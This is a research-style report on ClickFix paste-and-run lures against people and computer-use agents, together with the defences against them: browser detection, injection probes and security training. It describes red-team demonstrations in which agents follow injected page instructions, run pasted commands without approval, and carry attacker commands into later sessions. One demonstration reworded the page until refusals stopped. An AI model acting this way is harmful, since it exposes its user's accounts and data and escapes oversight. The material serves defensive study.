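# Defending people and computer-use agents against paste-and-run lures

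## How paste-and-run lures work on people and on agents

A paste-and-run lure is a deceptive web page or message that gets someone to copy a command and run it on their own computer. It usually poses as a check that the visitor is human or as a fix for a technical error. The command downloads malware. The best-known family of these lures is ClickFix, which the security company Proofpoint first observed in March 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Attacks Surge 517% in 2025* (2025). By the spring of 2026, ClickFix had become the leading way for criminals to deliver malware, according to the security firm ReliaQuest's analysis of attacks between 1 March and 31 May, reported in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (Palmer, 2026).

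Paste-and-run lures can also target computer-use agents, which are AI models that operate a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. Examples include OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude with its computer-use tools. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi et al., 2025) describes the loop these agents follow. The software takes a screenshot or reads the page's structure. The model combines this with its task and memory, reasons about the next step and emits an action. The loop then repeats, starting with the result of that action. An agent encounters the same web pages as its user, and if it can reach a terminal (a window that executes typed commands directly), it can also carry out the same instructions.

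### The five stages

A lure works in five stages: the target arrives at a page, the target believes the fake check on it, a command is copied to the clipboard, the target runs the command, and the consequences follow.

Microsoft has described phishing emails, malicious advertisements and hacked websites as the three main ways lures reach people. In May 2024 one criminal group sent tens of thousands of emails about payments and invoices to organisations in the United States and Canada. In April 2025 people who pressed play on pirate film sites opened scam pages in a new tab, including a ClickFix page. The advertising network involved could send tens of thousands of visitors, and possibly hundreds of thousands, to scam pages in one day. Another group, which had mostly relied on email, switched in March 2025 to breaking into legitimate sites, where visitors saw the real page for a moment before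 the lure replaced it. Hacked sites were still in heavy use in September 2026, when The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026) covered a report by the security company CTM360 based on 17,000 web addresses.

Lure pages persuade people by imitating real software and websites. Early ones copied a browser's crash message or a notice about a missing Word extension. Later ones copied the human-verification boxes of Google and Cloudflare, which people tick so often that they hardly notice them. Microsoft attributes the technique's success to people's readiness to solve minor technical problems themselves, and Infosecurity Magazine adds that they do this instead of telling the IT department. *Current ClickFix Threat Landscape Developments* (2026), from RH-ISAC, an information-sharing body for retail and hospitality companies, describes a January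 2026 variant called CrashFix that actually crashes the victim's browser and then offers to restore it.

The clipboard is the computer's short-term store for copied text, and a web page can write to it. Ordinary sites use this for their "copy" buttons. On a lure page, a script places the command on the clipboard when the visitor ticks the box or presses the button. The visitor has not selected the text and may never have seen it. Attackers often scramble the command, so even a visitor who looks at it may learn little.

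Then the page displays instructions for running what the visitor has "copied". On Windows, these usually direct the visitor to the Run dialog, a small box for typing commands that start programs. Microsoft thinks attackers expect most targets not to know what this box is for. Early lures sent people to a terminal instead, but warnings there may have put some of them off.

The harm depends on which malware the lure delivers. Microsoft most often saw Lumma Stealer, which steals information. Other campaigns delivered remote-control tools, loaders that bring in further malware, or rootkits, which embed themselves deep in the system. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), which draws on the company's own incident work, reports that ransomware or extortion came two to three weeks after a ClickFix foothold in the cases where its investigators could reconstruct the timeline.

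### Why file and attachment checks miss it

A typical paste-and-run attack gives email filters no malicious attachment to inspect and download scanners no malicious file saved by the browser. The email contains a link to a page with some text and a script that copies text, as thousands of harmless pages do. The malware arrives only after the victim runs the command, when a program that belongs to the operating system, rather than the browser, fetches it.

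The 2024 invoice campaign attached web pages to its emails, but Microsoft reports that attackers have since come to prefer links. They also disguise the links. In a June 2025 campaign that impersonated the US Social Security Administration, attackers sent the emails from a hacked but legitimate domain and routed the link through Google's advertising service. This helped the emails get past filters and defeated the usual advice to check where a link points before clicking.

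The malware can be several steps removed from anything a filter sees, as in a campaign against Portuguese organisations that Microsoft first identified in May 2025. The phishing email's archive file contained only a web page that redirected the reader to a fake tax-authority site. The command from that site downloaded a script, which wrote a second script and scheduled it to run later. The second script downloaded a third, which checked for antivirus software and test environments, arranged a restart, and left behind a file that would try to download the malware after the restart. In the case Microsoft studied, the malware never arrived because the attackers had disabled the download line. Attackers often load the final program straight into memory, so it never reaches the disk as an ordinary program file.

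Palmer explains that many antivirus and defence tools class the action as legitimate because the user entered the command. Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025) makes the same point about traditional phishing protection. The attack gets past checks that wait for a bad file to arrive through the browser or mailbox, but it still leaves traces. A successful command in the Run dialog leaves an entry in Windows' records, and other software can detect a program that suddenly contacts an unknown server.

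### How common the lures are

Published figures on ClickFix count different things. The most quoted one comes from Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025). According to RH-ISAC, Microsoft's Defender Experts team saw ClickFix in 47% of its initial-access cases, where initial access is the way an intruder first gets in. One article in The Hacker News uses the same wording, but another, *Threat Actors Don’t Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026), gives the figure as 47% of attacks in Microsoft notifications. Either way, the figure covers what one company's analysts picked up, not all cyberattacks. The reporting year ran from July 2024 to June 2025, going by the dates that Microsoft (2026) gives in the next edition.

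ESET, an antivirus company, counts the attacks its own products detect. Infosecurity Magazine reports that ESET's ClickFix detections rose 517% in the first half of 2025, to about six times the previous number. ESET's half-year ran from December 2024 through May 2025, and ESET (2025) compares it with the second half of 2024. Large percentage increases are easier from a small base, so ClickFix's share of attacks is perhaps more useful. It made up nearly 8% of all the attacks ESET blocked in the same period, second only to phishing. This 8% and Microsoft's 47% are shares of different things. ESET counts attempts that its software stopped, most of them low-effort and automatic, while Microsoft's analysts count cases serious enough to reach them.

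ESET (2026) reports that its ClickFix detections more than doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Beazley Security found that 19% of its ransomware cases in the third quarter of 2026 began with malware, mostly ClickFix, so ClickFix started between about a tenth and a fifth of all the cases. Another 47% began with stolen credentials (the match with Microsoft's number is a coincidence), and 28% began with exploited external services.

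Part of the growth comes from the sale of ready-made kits. According to RH-ISAC, complete ClickFix kits sell on underground forums for $250 a month, or up to $1,800 for a lifetime licence with updates, so buyers don't need to know how to write malware. State groups have also adopted the technique. Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, used it against sensitive organisations in Ukraine.

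None of these figures measures the share of lure-page visitors who run the command. That share would be the most useful number for defenders, because training and warnings are meant to reduce it.

### The same lure against an agent

Unlike the evidence on people, the evidence on agents comes from demonstrations. Most involve indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden or visible instructions and follows them, although its user did not give them. Jones and colleagues point out that an agent that works from screenshots can be attacked through the screenshot itself. A filter that inspects only the text behind a page can miss words that appear in the image.

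Security researcher Johann Rehberger tried the lure used on people, with few changes, on an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He showed the result at a workshop in San Francisco on 15 May 2025 and described it in *AI ClickFix*, a post on his blog, Embrace the Red. ChatGPT wrote most of the demonstration website, which showed a fake validation check. When the agent clicked a button, a script on the page copied a command to the clipboard, and the page then displayed instructions for opening a terminal and running the command. Rehberger included a picture of the terminal's icon in the instructions so that the model could find it on the desktop. The agent followed the instructions, and the command downloaded and ran a script from his server.

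Rehberger built several variations and wrote that nearly all of them worked. One displayed the command as text instead of using the clipboard, and the agent typed it into the terminal. Claude sometimes refused, and Rehberger suspected that it had recognised the page as a human-verification check, which its training had taught it to hand back to the user. After he changed some of the wording, the refusals almost disappeared.

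This single demonstration established that the attack used on people can be adapted to an agent with very little work, but it comes from one researcher testing one model. He gives no number of attempts and no success rate, so "rarely" and "nearly all" are his impressions. He also adjusted the page until it worked, as a real attacker would, so the result describes a lure tailored to its target. The model is now old, and Anthropic had released its successor by the time he published, so the demonstration doesn't show how often a current agent would fall for the page.

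Guardio, another security company, published a related attack called PromptFix in August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *“PromptFix” Attacks Could Supercharge Agentic AI Threats* recounts a scenario in which a scammer poses as the victim's doctor and sends a link to blood test results. The victim's AI agent follows the link to a page with a human-verification box. An invisible text field on the page contains a message that this is a special version the agent may solve for its user by clicking a button. In the test, the agent clicked the button, which downloaded a harmless file. PromptFix belongs to the paste-and-run family mainly because of its false check, since it ends in a download that a scanner could have inspected rather than a pasted command.

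Guardio's researchers argue that they misled the model as one would mislead a person, by appealing to its purpose of helping its user quickly, rather than confusing it as ordinary prompt injection does. Their argument has some merit, but they hid the text from people and addressed it to a machine, which makes it indirect prompt injection by the usual definition. Why the model follows the text matters for defence. Marking which text came from the page should help a good deal if the model mistakes that text for its user's. It will help less if the model distinguishes the two but follows the page anyway, because the instructions look like a sensible step in the user's task. Users often do want an agent to follow a web page's instructions, for instance when installing a program.

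MITRE, the American nonprofit that keeps the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has a separate entry for the technique, *AI Agent Clickbait*. It covers deceptive web content that baits an agent or an AI browser into clicking buttons, copying code or visiting pages, which can end with malicious code running on the user's operating system. The catalogue also includes Rehberger's case. PromptRiskDB's copy, *AI ClickFix*, breaks the case into eight steps, classes it as an exercise and links no known software vulnerability to it. The agent used its ordinary abilities, so there was no bug for a vendor to patch in the usual way.

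The last stage can give an attacker ongoing control of an agent. In a later demonstration described by MITRE (2026), researchers at the company HiddenLayer built a web page that made OpenClaw, an AI agent, run a script without approval. The script added instructions to the text that the agent would receive in future sessions, so the attacker could keep sending it commands from a remote server.

Attacks on AI systems are certainly under way, but neither of the following sources shows criminals using a paste-and-run lure against a working agent. Microsoft (2026), in a November summary of its latest *Digital Defense Report*, lists AI browsers (web browsers with a built-in AI assistant) as the first point of infection in incidents involving 57 families of malware. That count does not separate cases in which someone deceived the person using the browser from those in which someone deceived the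 agent inside it. LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026) describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026. During a security evaluation, an AI agent targeted a real open-source project on the live internet, worked out that an AI assistant was helping to run it, and wrote malicious code that machines could read but people could not see. The case involved no false check and no pasted command.

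This evidence includes no confirmed paste-and-run attack on an agent outside researchers' tests, but it is too thin to show that none has happened. Such an attack would be hard to recognise afterwards. Jones and colleagues observe that other systems cannot reliably tell an agent's actions from its user's, and an investigator who finds a pasted command in the records might well blame a careless employee.

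### How the two targets differ

At the first stage, people and agents differ mostly in supervision. A person who reaches the lure page through an email, an advertisement or a hacked site is at least looking at the screen, while an agent reaches it in the middle of a task and may open many pages that nobody else sees. In Guardio's hypothetical example, the patient would never have seen the fake verification box.

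People and agents differ most in why they believe a lure. People believe it out of ignorance and habit. Most do not know what the Run dialog does, and years of ticking boxes have taught them that a verification check is a nuisance to get through. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about commands, very likely including articles about ClickFix, yet Rehberger's agent still ran the command. Even a person who falls for a lure knows that the web page is not their employer, but the agent had no dependable way to tell instructions from content, because the user's request and the page's text reach the model together as much the same kind of input.

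A human victim doesn't see the command on the clipboard before pasting it. An agent may paste just as blindly, but it can also read a command off the page and type it, as Rehberger showed in one variation of the attack. A defence that watches only the clipboard therefore misses some attacks on agents.

A person has to take several unfamiliar steps to run the command, and each one leaves time for doubt or for a colleague to ask what they are doing. For an agent, the same steps are routine. Because people differ, a lure that fools one employee may fail on the next. An AI company runs many identical copies of one model, so an attacker who has tuned a page against one copy can expect it to work on many of the others. It won't work every time, since the same model can refuse on one run and comply on the next. Identical copies also help the defender, because a developer who corrects the model corrects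 every copy at once, which no employer can do with a workforce.

An agent running in its user's own session has all of that user's privileges, including access to accounts that are already logged in. Running the agent on a separate machine puts less at risk, but Embrace the Red warns that even an isolated machine may hold passwords, access keys or source code. An agent with a memory can also carry the attacker's instructions into later sessions, a risk with no real equivalent for a person who has pasted one bad command.

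### Where a defender can step in

Each stage offers a place to break the chain, and the attack fails if any one of the breaks holds.

| Stage | For people | For agents |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Detect and block the lure page | The same, inside the agent's browser |
| Belief | Train people to recognise lures | Train models to refuse, with an instruction hierarchy that ranks web text below the user |
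| Clipboard | Check what a page writes there | The same, though it misses commands that the agent types |
| Running the command | Paste warnings from the operating system; limits on which programs may run | A confirmation gate, where a person must approve the action; limits on which tools the agent may use |
| Consequences | Endpoint detection: software that records program activity and blocks suspicious behaviour | The same, plus a sandbox that restricts the files, credentials and networks within reach |

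Some of these defences are content checks, which are based on the wording of a page or command. Attackers can get around them by changing the wording, as they already do when they scramble their commands. Others are provenance checks, which are based only on where a command came from. Under these checks, a command is suspect if a web page has just placed it on the clipboard or an agent has read it from a page, even if it looks harmless. This requires a record of each command's origin, but Jones and colleagues found that current computer-use agents do not track where their input comes from.

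## Detecting the lure page before anyone acts on it

A defender who recognises a lure page can stop the attack before its target follows the instructions. Browser makers have long warned people about dangerous sites, and AI companies now scan what their agents read. Both have to find very few lures among a great many harmless pages, some of which look almost identical to lures.

### How a browser judges a page

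The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of web addresses already found to be malicious. When a person opens an address on the list, the browser shows a warning instead of the page. Chrome relies on Safe Browsing, a Google service that keeps such lists. *SENet* (Ozen, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) points out that blocklists record the location of malicious content, so an attacker can escape them by moving the same page to a new address.

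Malicious sites come and go faster than blocklists can be updated. Google found that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025, *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*). Security companies find many of these sites with crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically, but a ten-minute site may be gone before any crawler arrives. Some sites also show crawlers harmless content and show the scam only to human visitors.

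Chrome deals with both problems by inspecting the page in the user's browser. It checks the version the user sees, while the page is open, so it doesn't matter whether a crawler has visited the page or what the site would have shown the crawler. Google introduced this in May 2025 for tech support scams, which persuade people that their computer has a serious fault and then sell them useless repairs or ask for remote access.

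The 2025 check began when a page did something typical of these scams, such as trying to lock the keyboard. Chrome then used Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's device, to extract signals from the page's contents, such as the page's intent. Chrome sent those signals to Safe Browsing, which combined them with other information about the site and decided whether to warn the user.

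Inspecting pages in the live browser solves only part of the evasion problem. Bawa and colleagues named two remaining weaknesses that Google was still studying. A page could time its behaviour to avoid the inspection, or it could contain text meant to mislead the inspecting model, which is indirect prompt injection aimed at the detector.

In October 2026 Google moved the analysis to a model on its own servers for people who use Enhanced Protection, an opt-in mode of Safe Browsing. According to *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model assesses the brand the page represents, its purpose and the likelihood of a scam. Safe Browsing then combines this assessment with the domain's reputation and other signals to reach a verdict. The page text still comes from the user's browser, so the change keeps the advantage over crawlers, but users give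 up some privacy. Google says that Chrome sends the text only when a site shows strong signs of a scam, and that the company neither keeps the text nor trains models on it.

Combining domain reputation with branding helps because each is a weak signal alone. Many legitimate sites are new and have no reputation, and many legitimate pages carry Microsoft's logo, but a page that offers Microsoft support from an unknown domain is suspicious. The combination works less well for fake verification checks. Thousands of unrelated sites use Cloudflare's real check, so Cloudflare's brand on an unfamiliar domain is very weak evidence of a lure. Domain reputation can also mislead when attackers put the lure on a hacked site that already had a good reputation.

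A better clue is a verification check that tells people to run a command, since a real check has no reason to ask for that. A model that analyzes the intent of the text could detect this, but it is unclear to what extent Chrome's does. Pogorelec lists tech support, fake antivirus and fake browser update scams for the Gemini analysis. Chrome's specific measure against ClickFix, announced the same day, checks the commands people copy.

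### Chrome's two levels of warning

The October release also changed the warning that follows a verdict. Until then, a Safe Browsing site warning was a red screen that covered the whole page. According to Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, Google has now split its verdicts into two categories, as it did for downloaded files in 2024. Google still shows the red screen for "dangerous" sites, where it is confident and the risk of harm is high, but uses a milder warning for "suspicious" sites, where it is less sure. Li (2026), in *Google says Chrome’s Safe Browsing Enhanced Protection mode makes users 10x safer*, reports that the milder warning appears in the address bar.

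A page can trigger the milder warning just by resembling known malicious sites. Google says it wants to show more warnings, including on pages it would not have flagged before because the evidence was too weak for a red screen. This should help catch paste-and-run lures, whose pages closely resemble one another. But, as Rijo notes, Google has not published which patterns count as deceptive, where it draws the line between the two warning levels, or how many more warnings it expects. It also hasn't explained how the owner of a harmless site would learn of a mistaken warning or get it reviewed.

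The milder warning, in the address bar, will probably flag more lures than the red screen could but stop a smaller share of the people shown it. An address bar warning is easy to miss, especially when the page draws attention elsewhere, and anyone who follows the lure's instructions soon leaves the browser window.

### What "ten times safer" measures

Google says Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer from phishing, social engineering and other scams than Standard Protection does. Pogorelec reports that this figure is based on the average number of safety warnings users see in each mode. It does not measure infections, stolen money or malicious commands run.

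A tenfold increase in warnings can produce a large or small gain in safety. Suppose that users of each mode open 100 dangerous pages. If Standard Protection shows warnings on 9 of them and Enhanced Protection on 90, the number of pages without a warning falls from 91 to 10, which is close to the advertised improvement. If the numbers are 2 and 20, it falls only from 98 to 80, and most of the danger remains.

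Even this arithmetic assumes that every warning is correct and that everyone obeys it. A browser that warns on weaker evidence will show more warnings, right or wrong, and so raise the ratio. People who choose the stricter mode may also visit different sites from those who don't. An earlier version of the claim, in TechRadar's *Chrome has a new AI-powered ‘enhanced protection’ mode*, was that the mode kept users "twice as safe". The move from two to ten shows a fivefold improvement only if Google calculated both figures the same way, and even then the improvement would be in the number of warnings.

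The figure still has some value because, if it is right, Enhanced Protection warns people in many cases where Standard Protection doesn't, which gives it more chances to stop them. To show that people are safer, Google would have to assign the two modes at random and compare how many people in each group ended up with malware.

### SENet and the look of a page

Two years before Chrome's latest change, Ozen and colleagues tested whether a program could recognise a scam page by its appearance alone. They reasoned that a scam page has to look a certain way to fool people, and that scammers reuse the same design across many addresses. A detector that has learned the design should therefore recognise it at a new address.

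SENet is an image-recognition network trained to tell scam pages from harmless ones. To collect scam examples, its developers built a crawler that visited nearly 25,000 addresses linked to low-quality advertising networks, disguised itself as an ordinary visitor and clicked on things likely to lead to scams. Three experts labelled the results. With some older material, this produced 7,484 screenshots from 74 scam campaigns, taken at 30 screen sizes. For harmless examples, the developers took screenshots of pages from the web's 5,000 most popular sites. They then adapted an existing network to accept pictures of any size and trained it on both sets.

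On a test set of 500 scam screenshots and 500 harmless ones, SENet detected 99.6% of the scams at a false positive rate of 1%. These scams were new screenshots from campaigns in its training data. When the team held out ten campaigns in turn and tested SENet on each, overall detection fell to 92.5% at the same false positive rate. Detection also fell, to 61.6%, when the team added visual noise that a user might not notice, but retraining on such images raised it to 97.4%.

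SENet's most instructive failure for paste-and-run lures was on an almost blank page from a campaign that tricks people into accepting browser notifications. At the standard setting, SENet caught only 11 of the campaign's 60 screenshots, although a looser setting caught most of them. A fake verification check can be nearly as bare. SENet's training data also had no paste-and-run lures, only fake downloads, sweepstakes, tech support scams and a few other types. A screenshot classifier would also have to tell a fake check from the genuine one it copies, which is harder than telling a flashing lottery page from a newspaper's website.

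The team also built a browser extension to run SENet on the user's machine. The full network took about five seconds per page, which was too slow to be useful. A lighter one took about a fifth of a second but detected somewhat fewer scams. The team considered sending screenshots to a server that could run a larger model, but worried that this would add delay and reveal what people were viewing. Chrome's 2025 detector also ran on the device, but its 2026 version runs on a server. Both Chrome versions use a language model to interpret the page's contents, so they can detect an instruction in plain text that a classifier trained on the appearance of past scams might miss.

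### Why rare lures make false alarms common

When lures are rare, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. If 100 of one million page visits are to lures, a detector that catches 99% of lures raises 99 correct alarms and misses one lure. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless visits, or 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The real proportion of lures is unknown, so these are round numbers for illustration.

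If the false positive rate drops to 0.01% and nothing else changes, the detector still catches 99 lures but raises only about 100 false alarms, so about half of all alarms are real. Raising the detection rate to 100% instead would add only one correct alarm. Until a detector reaches a certain level of quality, its developer gains far more by reducing false alarms than by catching the last few lures.

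At its standard setting, SENet caught 496 of the 500 scams and wrongly flagged 2 of the 500 harmless pages. Nearly every alarm was correct, but half the pages in that test were scams. At the same error rates, SENet would raise about 99 correct alarms and 4,000 false ones over the million visits above. The number of false alarms could be even higher, because the harmless test pages came from popular, professionally built sites, and obscure parts of the web contain more unusual pages.

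A test of 500 harmless pages is also far too small to establish a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, a developer would have to test the detector on about 30,000 harmless pages without a single false alarm. Ozen and colleagues had collected almost 400,000 harmless screenshots, so they could have run a test that large.

Detectors can reach such low false positive rates by working in sequence. Suppose a first check that takes little compute passes on all 100 lures and 1% of the harmless pages. The second check then has to find 100 lures among roughly 10,000 harmless pages, a far better ratio than on the open web. If its false positive rate is also 1%, only about 100 false alarms remain. Chrome follows this pattern, running its language model on a page only after simpler signs have raised suspicion. The rates multiply this way only if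 the two checks make different mistakes, though, and both might well flag a small shop's badly made website on a new domain. The model also never examines a lure that the first check misses.

### Scanning what an agent reads

An agent that works inside a person's browser may get some protection from the browser's own warnings. Like a person, the agent will see a full-page red warning before it reaches the lure. But it will not see a warning in the address bar if it reads only the page's text or a screenshot of the page alone.

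AI companies scan content on its way to the model. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes how this works in the company's browser extension. Claude reads a page or an email by making a tool call, which returns the content as a tool result. Detectors that Anthropic calls probes examine each result for likely prompt injections. If a probe flags a result, the system warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user before acting. A separate classifier reviews Claude's actions before they run. When an attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library that it uses to train later models and detectors.

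In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic reports tests with the probes on and off. The attacker was a program from the security company Gray Swan that had practised on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. The tests covered 40 coding scenarios and 14 in which the model operated a computer through its screen. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on. The coding columns show results for the stronger of two attackers.

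| Model | Coding, no probes | Coding, with probes | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 2.50% | 1.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 2.25% | 1.46% |

Across the four models, the probes prevented about two-thirds of the successful coding attacks but only about a quarter of the successful computer-use attacks. Computer use is the closer match to a paste-and-run lure, which an agent encounters on a screen. Few computer-use attacks succeeded to begin with (two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 in each condition), so the probes had little left to stop. They helped much more with Sonnet 5 when its extended reasoning was off, cutting the attack success rate from 4.86% to 1.04%. These results suggest that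 the models now provide most of the resistance in computer use, and that the protection the probes add varies.

The coding results also suggest a risk in combining detectors. When a separate filter flags a request as possible hacking, Anthropic switches from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Fable 5.1's run of the stronger coding test, every successful attack happened while Opus 4.8 was answering. A lure that asks an agent to run a suspicious command could plausibly trigger the same filter, although only 10% of requests in the computer-use test went to the older model.

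Anthropic's older figures show that a detector that has learned to catch current attacks can do little against later ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that improved safeguards had reduced the success rate of its own automated attacker against Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. It later reported that stronger attacks from professional testers on the same model succeeded 17.6% of the time with no safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards of November 2025. The two tests used somewhat different settings, but that probably doesn't explain such a large contrast. VentureBeat reports another modest result from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the breach rate by the 200th attempt on a computer-use system was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

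Anthropic's browser tests on current models compare running without safeguards to running with both probes and the action classifier. The combination stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, but this result doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

OpenAI has described similar detectors in less detail. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the company's newest results in August 2026. GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct prompt injection, but attacks succeeded more often when they came through tools and external content. A lure page is external content, so the weaker result applies here. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge in its writing about the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) mentions automated monitors and filters that the company can update quickly as new attacks appear, but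 its figures are for the model without them. In one test using a visual browser, the model ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions. OpenAI says that Operator, its first computer-use product, already had active monitoring as one of several layers. Google has also described real-time threat detection for its agent in Chrome, along with a separate model that vets the agent's actions.

All these rates are for prompt injection in general, so they don't show how well any detector recognises a fake verification page. The closest description comes from Anthropic, which in November 2025 listed "deceptive UI elements" among the things its classifiers look for, along with hidden text and manipulated images. A false verification box would fit that category. It is harder to predict whether a classifier would flag one, because a lure written for people looks like a step in the task, not an attempt to override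 it. Developers could find out by testing their detectors on a mix of fake checks, real checks and honest installation pages, which also include commands for readers to run.

A defender can't use the probes' results in the base-rate example because Anthropic's table doesn't show what share of malicious pages the probes flagged or how often they flagged harmless ones. It shows how much the probes reduced successful attacks, which depends partly on what the model did after a warning.

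### Who pays for a false alarm

For a person, a false alarm is an interruption. A mistaken red screen blocks a page the person wanted, so Google needs strong evidence before showing one. The milder warning takes only a glance to read, so Google can accept more mistakes. But with each mistake, people learn that warnings are usually wrong, and they may come to distrust the red screen too. The owner of a wrongly flagged site also loses visitors.

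An agent doesn't get annoyed by warnings, so a developer can warn it much more freely than a person. If the warning only tells the model to be careful, a false alarm does almost no harm, but the decision is left to the same model that the lure is designed to deceive. Stopping the task until the user answers defeats the lure, but any harmless task that sets off the detector while the user is away also fails.

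False positives are a bigger problem for agents than for people because agents can open many more pages. At a false positive rate of 1%, an agent that opens 1,000 harmless pages a day would stop ten times a day, and few people would keep using it. At 0.01%, it would stop about once every ten days. A developer who can't reach that rate could have the detector restrict the agent instead of halting it, for example by blocking the terminal for the rest of the task after a suspicious page. Most browsing tasks don't need a terminal, so most false alarms would then go unnoticed.

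## Training people and models to refuse the instructions

Some lures will get past any detector, so the next defence is for the targeted person or model to refuse to run the command. Employers try to teach people to do this through security awareness training. AI companies train their models to give the text of a web page less authority than the user's request.

### The rule that awareness campaigns teach

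Campaigns against paste-and-run lures teach that no genuine verification check involves running a command. The University of Florida's advice page *ClickFix Attacks* gives the broader rule that a legitimate website should never require users to paste anything outside the browser.

The broad version covers the fake Windows updates, fake Chrome errors and fake tech support pages that the university lists, as well as the false verification checks that the narrow version covers. But the broad version has exceptions, because many software projects publish commands for users to paste into a terminal. Programmers will often meet these exceptions and may stop taking the rule seriously, so an employer might do better to teach them the narrow version.

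Either version improves on the older advice to look for spelling mistakes or a strange address. A lure on a hacked site has a real address and may contain no mistakes, but it still has to get the visitor to run something.

People can follow the rule only if they recognise what the page is asking them to do. The university warns that lures often describe physical actions without mentioning that the visitor is about to paste text. Many people also don't know what "outside the browser" means. Taggart Tech's *ClickFix Fixes Ranked* (2025), a post by a security practitioner who once did tech support for students and teachers, argues that most users see no boundary between the browser and the operating system. A picture of the Run dialog, with advice to stop if a website sends you there, would probably help these users more than an abstract rule.

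Awareness pages also cover what to do after a mistake. The University of Florida tells people to disconnect the computer from the network, leave it switched on and report the attack immediately. Beazley Security found that ransomware or extortion came two to three weeks after attackers first gained access, so a quick report can still prevent the worst damage.

### What trials of phishing training found

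The best field evidence on security training comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues. The study analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, sent to 19,789 employees in 2023.

The centre assigned employees at random to five groups of about 3,950. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link in a simulated email landed on a training page. The page was either static text or an interactive exercise, and it gave either general tips or tips about that particular email. The fifth group, the control, saw only an error message. Everyone received one simulated email a month, in an order that varied between employees so that the researchers could separate the effect of training from the persuasiveness of each email.

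Across the ten emails, the trained employees' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The effect is probably real, but the choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake Outlook password message, while 31% clicked on a fake notice of a change to the vacation policy.

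The employees also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. Ho and colleagues conclude that the annual course offers no clear benefit. But this part of the study had no untrained group, so a permanent effect would produce the same result as no effect, although earlier research makes a permanent effect unlikely.

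The benefit was small partly because hardly anyone absorbed the training. The training page opened only for people who clicked, about 10% of recipients in a typical exercise. Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. In a typical month, then, only about two or three in every 100 employees finished any training.

Employees who completed an interactive training session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who were given one but didn't finish it. The exercise may help people who finish it, or careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation because employees who completed a static page showed no such improvement. But employees had to answer every question to complete the interactive exercise and only had to click at the bottom of the static page, so finishing the exercise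 may be a much better sign that an employee is careful. For static training, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking, perhaps because only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several.

Earlier randomised trials also found little benefit from training. Ho and colleagues describe one by Lain and colleagues in which 14,000 employees took part over 15 months. Those who received training did slightly worse than the control group. A smaller follow-up found a modest benefit, but an email that only warned of consequences for future failures worked just as well. A trial by Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference. Laboratory studies have had much more favourable results, but their volunteers agreed to spend time on the material, up to 15 minutes in one study.

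The follow-up by Lain and colleagues suggests that most of the benefit of training may come from reminders. The San Diego trial can't test this, because its control group also received the simulated emails. It measures what the training page adds to those emails, which might have some value on their own.

The San Diego trial also ended before Proofpoint first saw ClickFix, and it counted a click on a link as a failure. In a paste-and-run attack, the click only opens the lure page, and each later step gives a trained person another chance to remember a rule much simpler than the usual list of phishing signs. Training might therefore work better against these lures than against ordinary phishing, although an employee who closes the training page after ten seconds won't learn even a simple rule. To test whether it does work better, a trial would have to count the commands people run.

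### Why people miss rare lures

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, for example when they search X-ray images of luggage for weapons. Malicious emails are rare for most employees. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month for 23,000 employees, and its filter blocks half. The magazine estimates that about 15,000 malicious emails could still get through, or one in every 1,000 delivered. The average employee would then receive about 650 emails a month, with less than one malicious email among them.

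One cause of the extra misses is that people reasonably demand more evidence for something rare. Suppose that falling for a lure does 100 times as much harm as leaving a genuine page. If one verification page in 1,000 is a lure, leaving makes sense only when the warning signs are at least ten times as common on lures as on genuine pages. If one page in 100,000 is a lure, the signs have to be about 1,000 times as common. A close copy of a real check gives much weaker evidence than that, so even someone who weighs the evidence sensibly will follow the instructions.

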